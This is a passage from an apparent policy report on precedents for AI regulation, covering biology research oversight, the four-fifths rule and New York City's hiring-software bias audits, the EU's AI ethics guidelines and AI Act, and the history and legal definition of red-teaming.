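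Nobody has shown that any version of the policy prevented an accident or an attack, and such events are so rare that comparing accident rates before and after each version would provide little evidence of its effect.

### What carries over to AI

Rules on dangerous AI capabilities also rely heavily on developers to identify the dangers themselves. A developer usually knows its model better than any regulator, but reporting a danger goes against its interests. The 2017 process shows the weakness of a panel that sees only what others choose to refer. To avoid this, regulators need to check some of the models that developers have declared safe, as the 2026 biology policy allows for research projects.

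Definitions of dangerous AI will probably become outdated too. The 2012 list omitted coronaviruses, one of which caused a pandemic eight years later, and AI models change much faster than microbes do. A legislature that lists dangerous capabilities therefore needs a quick way to revise the list and a general test for dangers it did not foresee.

Federal funding gives a government much less power over AI than over biology. A university that loses its federal grants may have to close laboratories, while the leading AI companies depend mainly on investors and customers. Governments can set conditions when they buy AI systems, but they need a law with its own penalties to bind a company that does not want their contracts.

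Reviewers in biology also have to predict what an experiment will produce, because making a more transmissible virus to measure it creates the danger they want to avoid. An AI developer can test a model after training and before release, usually without causing the harm in question. Defining danger by measured ability is therefore more practical in AI than in biology, if the tests are good enough. But an AI rule has no equivalent of the 15 named agents, which an administrator could check for in a grant application. The closest substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count but less informative about what a model can do.

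The biology policy does not restrict most computer work. Scientists may use federal money to develop models that design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology.

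## Bias audits in hiring, 1978 to 2026: a required test and its results

Unequal results in hiring are easier to measure than the danger of an experiment on a virus, because an employer can count how many men and women pass a test. In 1978, US agencies adopted a simple ratio for comparing such counts, and New York City later based a compulsory audit of hiring software on that ratio. This is the closest earlier case of a measurement becoming a legal requirement for organisations that use algorithms.

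### The four-fifths rule

In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, an electricity company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that Title VII forbids practices with this effect, even when the employer does not intend to discriminate, unless the employer can show that they are related to job performance. Lawyers call this doctrine disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991.

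The doctrine does not define how large a disparity must be to count. Federal agencies at first issued separate standards, which led to sporadic enforcement, according to *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures* from SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work and design hiring tests. In August 1978 four agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted joint guidelines. Dan Biddle, who wrote a manual on the subject, traces the threshold they chose to a panel of specialists that California's fair employment agency convened in 1971.

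The four-fifths rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), compares groups' selection rates, meaning the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives what auditors now call the impact ratio. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a disparity that the employer may have to justify.

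Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's hiring rate is 0.70 times the men's (0.42 divided by 0.60), so the rule flags the test. If the employer had treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time.

Suppose ten men and ten women apply, and the employer hires four men and three women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75. The rule flags this test too, but hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. Even if every applicant had the same 35% chance, the two groups would differ by at least one hire about four times in five.

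With large numbers of applicants, the rule can make the opposite error and miss a real disparity. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply and the employer hires 50% of the men and 42% of the women, the ratio is 0.84, which is not flagged. Yet the employer has hired 800 fewer women than men, a difference that chance cannot plausibly explain.

The agencies knew about both problems. The guidelines allow officials to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers, and to act on a higher one if the difference is statistically and practically significant. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* describes the ratio as a rule of thumb that keeps the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies and is "not intended as a legal definition". In its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 black applicants. The ratio is again 0.75, but the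 agencies would not assume adverse impact without other evidence, because hiring one more black applicant in place of a white one would have reversed the gap.

Psychologists continued to debate how to combine the ratio with tests of statistical significance. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, listed this among the issues the agencies might consider in a revision of the guidelines, but the agencies never made that revision.

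An employer whose test had an adverse impact could still use it after validating it, which meant showing that it measured something the job required. For example, the employer could show that people with higher scores later did better work, or that the test contained a representative sample of the job's tasks. A strength test for firefighters could therefore fail the four-fifths rule and still be lawful.

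Passing the four-fifths rule is not evidence that a hiring tool works. With enough applicants, an employer that chose its staff by lottery would almost certainly pass, although a lottery cannot predict job performance. The guidelines would not require this employer to validate the lottery, because they require validation only where there is adverse impact.

### New York's annual audit

New York City's Local Law 144 applies the same ratio to software. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It bans employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses such a tool. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this the most developed audit mandate for AI in American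 and European law.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Many tools score applicants instead of accepting or rejecting them, and for these the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer may publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although a rejected applicant might sue under Title VII. The auditor does not have to check whether the tool predicts job performance. Employers had to justify a low ratio under the federal guidelines, but New York only requires them to publish it. By the standards applied to the earlier cases, the city reshaped the framework into a duty to disclose.

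The city narrowed the law further in its final rules of April 2023. The statute covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's own judgement. Under the rules, a tool meets this test only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

If a company's software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter automatically interviews the top 20, the law applies. It does not apply if the recruiter also reads every CV and gives the CVs at least as much weight as the rank, even if the software strongly influences how the recruiter reads them. The company decides how much weight its recruiters give the rank, and outsiders have almost no way to check.

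The city chose a criterion that depends on what happens inside the employer's office. It could instead have covered all software that scores or ranks applicants, and an inspector could have identified such software by examining the product itself. There are still reasons to keep the definition narrow. Audits cost money, and a tool that plays a minor part in a decision may do little harm. A definition that covered every program a recruiter consults would require audits of some ordinary software.

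The rules also left auditors a good deal of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose auditing firm Eticas collected and analysed audits conducted under the law, describe similar difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), including problems with the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups. An auditor may, for instance, leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

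Another problem is that pooling data can hide differences in results. A software vendor can give an auditor data from many employers at once, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's worked example appears to merge it all, without distinguishing between positions or even employers.

| Position | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 32 of 40 (80%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 0.75 |
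| Analyst | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 40 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 44 of 100 (44%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.95 |

For each job, the tool selects women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men, but the pooled rates are nearly equal because a larger share of women than men applied for the job that was easier to get. An employer that published only the pooled ratio would have followed the city's guidance, but a woman applying for either job could not learn about her own chances from that ratio.

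### Why so few audits appeared

Employers published few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only nineteen in the law's first six months.

The most systematic check is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant would, for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

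The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software at all. Others may use it but give its output too little weight for the law to apply, or believe in good faith that they do. Outsiders cannot distinguish these employers from those violating the law, a problem Wright and colleagues named "null compliance". The study therefore shows that the law produced little public information, but not how many employers disobeyed it.

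Nearly all the audits that the students found reported ratios above 0.80. Most hiring software may treat groups roughly equally, but the published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer that sees a low ratio has good reasons to stop using the tool in New York, or to give it less weight and conclude that the law no longer applies. If employers did abandon biased tools, the law would have helped applicants without any public record of it, though nobody seems to have measured how often this happened.

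For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They concluded that it had not created an effective auditing system. The city had not clearly defined which tools the law covered or who counted as an auditor, so vendors, employers and auditors worked out for themselves what it required. Auditors had trouble getting data and disagreed about who was a legitimate auditor, a question that also arises for auditors of frontier AI developers. Interviewees also said that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but they help explain the results of the website search.

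This is close to legal endogeneity, but Edelman's theory starts from vague law, and Local Law 144 contains an exact formula for the ratio. The law's scope is vague, so employers could decide that it did not apply to them instead of reinterpreting the ratio.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that found this enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

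The Comptroller's figure is stronger evidence of weak enforcement by the department than of violations by the companies. Some of the 17 cases might be lawful, because the city would have to show how much weight an employer gave the software to prove a violation. But the department found only one case where others found 17 worth investigating, so it is probably not checking thoroughly.

The department also handled complaints badly, and complaints were unlikely to reveal much anyway. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that software is screening them. An applicant who never received the required notice has no reason to complain about a missing audit. Fines are also modest, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use counts as a separate violation.

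Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department committed to adopting most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. Better enforcement could catch employers that ignore the law, but not those that lawfully place themselves outside it. Reaching those employers would require a broader definition, or a duty for employers to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

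Some auditors defend the general approach. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of conducting these audits, argues that AI auditing can develop as financial auditing did, with agreed criteria and outside checks on the auditors. Such criteria and checks might make the published ratios more reliable. But Power's criticism of auditing would still apply, because even an accurate ratio would not show an applicant whether the tool measures anything relevant to the job.

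### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

While New York was being told to enforce its law more strictly, the federal government turned against disparate impact, the legal doctrine behind the ratio. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The EEOC had already removed from its website a 2023 document on how employers could check algorithmic hiring tools for adverse impact.

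The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which declares the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear lawsuits over unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid being sued. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009, finding that it had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case.

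The incentive is real, and publishing the ratio could strengthen it, since the quickest way to improve the ratio is to select more people from the group with the lower rate. But the guidelines also let employers keep a test with unequal results if they showed it was valid. The Office of Legal Counsel considers proving validity too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that compares test scores with job performance, and thinks most employers cannot understand the requirements.

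Under the opinion, aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements would instead be presumed job-related. A practice could create liability only if it had no plausible connection to the work, and the person suing would also have to prove that an equally effective alternative would cause less disparity. On this reading, disparate impact is a tool for detecting hidden intent. The opinion departs far from the 1971 case that created the doctrine, in which the Supreme Court said that a lack of intent was no excuse.

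The opinion binds only the EEOC, and workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. Former agency leaders have warned that relying on it is risky for employers (Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026)).

Agencies have nevertheless begun to act on it. In July the federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations but kept the requirement that hiring tests relate to the job. The same month the EEOC voted 2 to 1 to propose ending the annual reports that larger private employers have submitted since 1966 on the race and sex of their workers. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC has used these data to set its priorities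 and guide some investigations. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Civil rights groups reply that the agency will find it harder to detect discrimination without the reports.

The EEOC also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines. It projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have been issued by early December. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. The government renewed its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, two weeks after its lawyers called the guidelines unconstitutional (DirectEmployers (2026)).

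Local Law 144 does not depend on the federal guidelines, because the city's rules contain their own formula. Federal policy may still affect how employers respond to the law. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants evidence for a Title VII lawsuit, so it has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the city's law. If courts accept the Justice Department's reading, publishing a low ratio will be less risky, but employers will also have less reason to replace the tool that produced it.

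## AI ethics principles, 2018 to 2026: from bioethics to the EU AI Act

The EU also regulates hiring software, but its rules grew out of a list of ethical principles and contain no ratio. A mostly academic group borrowed the principles from medical ethics in 2018. A European Commission expert group revised them in 2019, and the AI Act made some of them binding in 2024.

### From medicine to AI

By 2018 so many organisations had published principles for AI that a European project called AI4People merged existing lists instead of writing another. The philosopher Luciano Floridi chaired its scientific committee. Its report was written mostly by academics, along with employees of IBM and of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies.

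*AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six documents, including a set of principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar and a report by a House of Lords committee. It found that most of the 47 principles in these documents fitted under the four principles of bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

The principles changed somewhat when they moved from bioethics to AI. In medicine, autonomy is a patient's right to decide about treatment. People who use AI willingly hand over some of their decisions, so the report defines autonomy as the power to choose which decisions to delegate and to take them back later.

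The report adds a fifth principle, explicability, which covers intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). A few people build systems that affect almost everyone, and often only experts can understand them. Without explicability, nobody could check whether a system did good, avoided harm or treated people justly.

Similar lists of principles are weak evidence that the people who wrote them agree about what to do. Floridi and colleagues noticed that the six documents left it unclear whether developers or the machines themselves must avoid doing harm. Justice could mean correcting past discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI or preventing new harms. The five principles in AI4People are broad enough to cover all these meanings without specifying which one applies, and, like those in the Belmont Report, they are not ranked.

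Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford philosopher, made a more basic objection in 2019. He argued that AI developers had none of the conditions that make principles work in medicine, where doctors share the aim of helping patients, owe them legal duties, have a long tradition of applying principles to cases and can lose their licence.

AI4People also made 20 recommendations alongside its principles, including an EU agency that would evaluate AI products scientifically, much as the European Medicines Agency evaluates drugs. It also proposed compulsory insurance for some kinds of AI, an "AI ombudsperson", a public process for deciding which tasks AI should never perform, and a right to a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" of important decisions.

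### Which requirements became law

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, including Floridi and several of his AI4People co-authors. The group's draft of December 2018 contained all five AI4People principles. The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, dropped beneficence as a separate principle and kept the other four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The group derived seven requirements from these principles, with a list of questions that developers could use to assess themselves.

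The guidelines were soft law. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add an article to the AI Act requiring everyone the Act covers to make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven requirements, even for low-risk systems. The final Act omits this article and instead lists all seven requirements in Recital 27, which describes them as non-binding. Recitals are part of the preamble, which explains the law but creates no duties.

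The binding versions apply mainly to high-risk systems. These include software for hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

| Requirement of 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems | Left to other laws or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee, overrule and stop the system | Broader effects on people's autonomy, apart from a ban on harmful manipulation |
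| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality standards for the data used to build the system | Privacy itself, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: documentation, logs and instructions for users; Article 86: explanations for affected people | Most information for the wider public |
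| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: a search for bias in the data and steps to reduce it | Diverse design teams and consultation of affected groups |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | Almost everything: Recital 27 and the voluntary codes of conduct in Article 95 |
| Accountability | Articles 17 and 43: a quality management system and a conformity assessment | Compensation for people whom a system harms |

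The requirements that engineers can test or document became articles of the EU AI Act. Beneficence became weaker at each step. It was a full principle in 2018, survived in 2019 mainly as societal and environmental well-being, and under the Act imposes no duty on the makers of high-risk systems. Separate rules do require makers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy use.

Redress also shrank. The Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority but gives them no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

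By the standards used for the earlier cases, the EU adopted the requirements on oversight and robustness, at least in the text of the law. It reshaped fairness into a duty to examine data and dropped societal well-being as an obligation for high-risk systems. None of the requirements can count as hollowed out yet, because companies do not have to comply with the high-risk duties until December 2027.

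### Ethics as product safety

The AI Act takes its method from EU laws on products such as toys and lifts. Since 1985 such laws have set out only "essential requirements" and left the details to technical standards. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that the Act's high-risk requirements are deliberately abstract and that industry experts draft the standards that make them concrete. Following a standard is voluntary, but if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

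A company that sells software for ranking CVs will have to identify the risks, check its data for bias, test the software's accuracy, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It will then assess its own compliance, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys, and register the software in an EU database. No outside body has to examine the software before it goes on sale. Among stand-alone systems, only some biometric ones need an outside assessor.

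The AI Act therefore requires companies to do much more internal work than New York's bias audit law does, but makes little of that work public. Neither law sets a limit on unequal results.

The European law does handle exemptions better than New York's. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) can decide that its hiring tool is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But it must still register the tool, so outsiders can see that it has claimed an exemption. Employers in New York can put themselves outside their law's scope without telling anyone. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement. Parliament and the member states refused but simplified the procedure, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

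Medical ethics centres on what a doctor owes a patient. Some of that focus on the person affected was lost in the change from ethics to product safety law, which mostly concerns what a manufacturer owes the authorities. The Act requires providers to reduce risks until those that remain are "acceptable". Engineers can estimate how often a lift's brakes will fail, and regulators can agree on a tolerable rate, but there is no agreed figure for tolerable discrimination. The provider is the first to judge what is acceptable, using a technical standard as a guide.

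Product safety law has penalties that the ethics guidelines lacked. Authorities will be able to take an unlawful high-risk system off the market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee drafting the AI standards. In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, "market driven" activity and said it could not interfere with the technical content of standards that comply with EU law. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work but do not draft standards. Corporate Europe Observatory had earlier asked which organisations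 the committee's experts worked for, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing this.

The Commission does have some control. Its officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it can refuse to endorse a finished standard. Parliament or a member state can object even after the Commission endorses one. The complaint still had some success, and the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

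Edelman showed that American judges came to defer to employers' procedures only gradually. In the AI Act, lawmakers promised such deference in advance, for standards that nobody had yet written. The Commission's review of these standards is therefore the main protection against industry defining the law for itself, and the Commission has completed that review for only one standard so far.

### The dispute over red lines

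The expert group disagreed most sharply about what AI should never do. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and a machine learning specialist from the retailer Zalando drafted "red lines" for the group, uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

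The group's chairman, a former Nokia executive, then asked whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed, Metzinger recounts in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion article published with the guidelines in April 2019. After that, he writes, industry representatives and members who wanted a "positive vision" insisted on deleting the term "red lines". The published guidelines use "critical concerns" instead.

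Metzinger (2019) had already complained, in slides for an event at the European Parliament in March, that no non-negotiable red lines were left and that industry dominated the guidelines. Another member, the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems also disappeared. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had helped Metzinger with text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment.

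These accounts all come from people who lost the argument, but they agree on what the group deleted. They are less reliable on motives, since some members may have believed that ethics guidelines should encourage good practice and leave bans to legislators. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl called the guidelines a breakthrough by a very diverse group. Even Metzinger thought they were the best text of their kind in the world, though he considered them a compromise and was "not proud" of them.

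Article 5 of the AI Act bans social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the mass collection of facial images from the internet. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. These rules have applied since February 2025. Amendments passed in 2026 added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban has been in force since 2 December.

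The EU AI Act bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, for both companies and governments. The Act does not apply to military systems, so it does not restrict autonomous weapons. It also does not ban systems that people cannot understand or control.

It is hard to say how much the guidelines contributed to these prohibitions. The same expert group asked for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in its policy recommendations of June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. But when the Commission set out its plans in a White Paper in February 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. Deleting the red lines did not prevent a ban on social scoring, though it may have weakened the case for other bans.

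### Was it ethics washing?

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to appear responsible while avoiding binding rules. Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time" and distract the public. He also thought "trustworthy AI" was nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy, and owning reliable machines does not make an untrustworthy company better.

Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, makes the charge in more legal terms. The guidelines were to build on principles from the EU's main ethics advisory body. Those principles mixed human dignity, a fundamental right, with sustainability, which is not one, and left out rights such as freedom of assembly. Wagner thinks such lists blur the line between ethics and rights. People already have their rights, and a company may not choose among them as it can among ethical values.

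Defenders of the guidelines can point out that the text requires trustworthy AI to be lawful as well as ethical, so it does not offer ethics as a substitute for law. In 2020 the legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against "ethics bashing", treating all moral philosophy as corporate publicity. Critics also need moral arguments to explain what is wrong with a company's conduct.

If ethics was meant to delay legislation, it caused little delay at first. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate for Commission president, and the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years after the guidelines. The charge is more convincing when applied to the guidelines' content, because the members who wanted prohibitions had to give way to those who did not. The longest delay came later, while engineers were writing standards, and had little to do with ethics.

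### A right to explanation

Courts also made explicability a legal requirement under the older GDPR. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Recital 71 goes further and mentions a right to an explanation of the decision reached.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that it would not. An earlier draft of the regulation had put this right in a binding article, but the final text mentioned it only in a non-binding recital. Wachter and her coauthors thought companies had to describe in general how a system worked, not why it had rejected a particular person. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights,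 such as the right to contest a decision, and that doing so often requires an explanation.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right would achieve much even if it existed. It would leave individuals to find and fight errors by themselves, a burden similar to that of privacy notices.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit agency is therefore not exempt from the rules on automated decisions just because someone at the bank makes the final decision.

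On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can find out about an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, since most people could not understand it, but showing how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

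The ruling settled most of the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, although companies do not have to disclose the whole algorithm. The Court considered whether the customer could understand and challenge the result. Unlike American judges in harassment cases, it did not accept a company's own procedures as sufficient.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the idea to decisions in which people take part. If an employer rejects an applicant on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and the applicant believes this has harmed their fundamental rights, the employer must give a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to what AI4People recommended in 2018. But the employer may know little about how the vendor's software works, so the quality of the explanation will depend on the vendor's instructions.

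It is unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. The EU has postponed most of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86 is outside that chapter but applies only to systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk.

### High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, before the Act had passed, and wanted them by April 2025. That month, the two bodies told Euronews (2025) that the work would continue into 2026. They later decided to let a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would also skip the final formal vote if the consultation on a draft went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. This saves time, but the first version of a standard may contain faults that reviewers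 had already pointed out.

It did not save enough time, and in June 2026 Parliament and the member states approved amendments to the Act. They published these on 24 July, nine days before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit, were due to begin. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

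The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It says the amendments do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks. That may be true of the Act's eventual requirements, but job applicants will go without most of that protection for another 16 months. Companies could legally have complied without the standards, which are voluntary, but in practice the missed deadlines of private standards bodies were enough to postpone the law.

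Cooley notes that a provider can generally keep selling a high-risk system without meeting the new duties if it lawfully puts the system on the market before the new date in December 2027 and does not significantly change its design. This gives vendors a reason to release products before then and avoid significant design changes afterward, although few AI products stay unchanged for long.

The amendments also weaken some duties permanently. Companies must still take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to "ensure" that staff understand it well enough. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will have to meet requirements in a separate machinery law.

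Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. These organisations will have to use the finished template and send their results to the authorities. A common template makes it easier to compare assessments and notice missing ones, but Michael Power's work on auditing suggests that some organisations will treat filling it in as the whole task.

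The first finished standard, EN 18286, concerns quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. A company can use it to show that it has proper procedures, but not that its software is accurate or treats applicants fairly. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

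The other standards, on subjects such as risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties start once the standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Parliament and the member states made those dates fixed instead, so the duties will begin then even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers grant another postponement.

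## Red-teaming, 2023 to 2026: an open-ended practice gets a legal definition

Some duties under the AI Act took effect before the technical standards were finished. Since August 2025 the Act has applied to general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. If such a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must conduct and document adversarial testing. Most people in AI call this red-teaming, a term that had a broader meaning in the military.

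### From war games to chatbots

In the early nineteenth century the Prussian army trained with a tabletop war game, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. In 1973 Israeli intelligence analysts wrongly agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat, and Israeli intelligence afterwards set up a unit to argue against prevailing opinion. After the September 2001 attacks the Pentagon created formal red teams, and an army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

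Computer security adopted the idea in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators simulate attacks on classified systems. Later exercises also tested whether an intruder could walk into a building or deceive an employee.

A red team was useful because its members had not made what they were testing and had no stake in its success. They looked at it as an enemy would and could notice weaknesses its makers had no reason to look for. Military red teams could also question the plan itself, for example by arguing that it rested on a false assumption.

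According to Majumdar and colleagues, hardly anyone in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The term then spread quickly. A UK government paper on safety practices lists model evaluations and red-teaming among the measures that many leading companies committed to in July 2023. By October, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023), the term covered any programme that let users try prompts to see which produced bad results.

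Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI companies have lost a valuable part of red-teaming. Most AI red teams look for flaws in a finished model. The researchers want them to start before the model exists, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all and whom the system might harm, and to continue until the company retires the model. Their argument is conceptual, with no new data, and they do not show that red teams improved military plans. They also concede that security methods may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is harder to predict. Even so, they identify a part of the practice that a legal definition could easily omit.

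### Four legal texts

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". It added that this testing "often" takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" perform it. The definition required none of these conditions, and it did not require testers to be independent. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that it was broader than the usual definition in security and did not require testers to act as adversaries.

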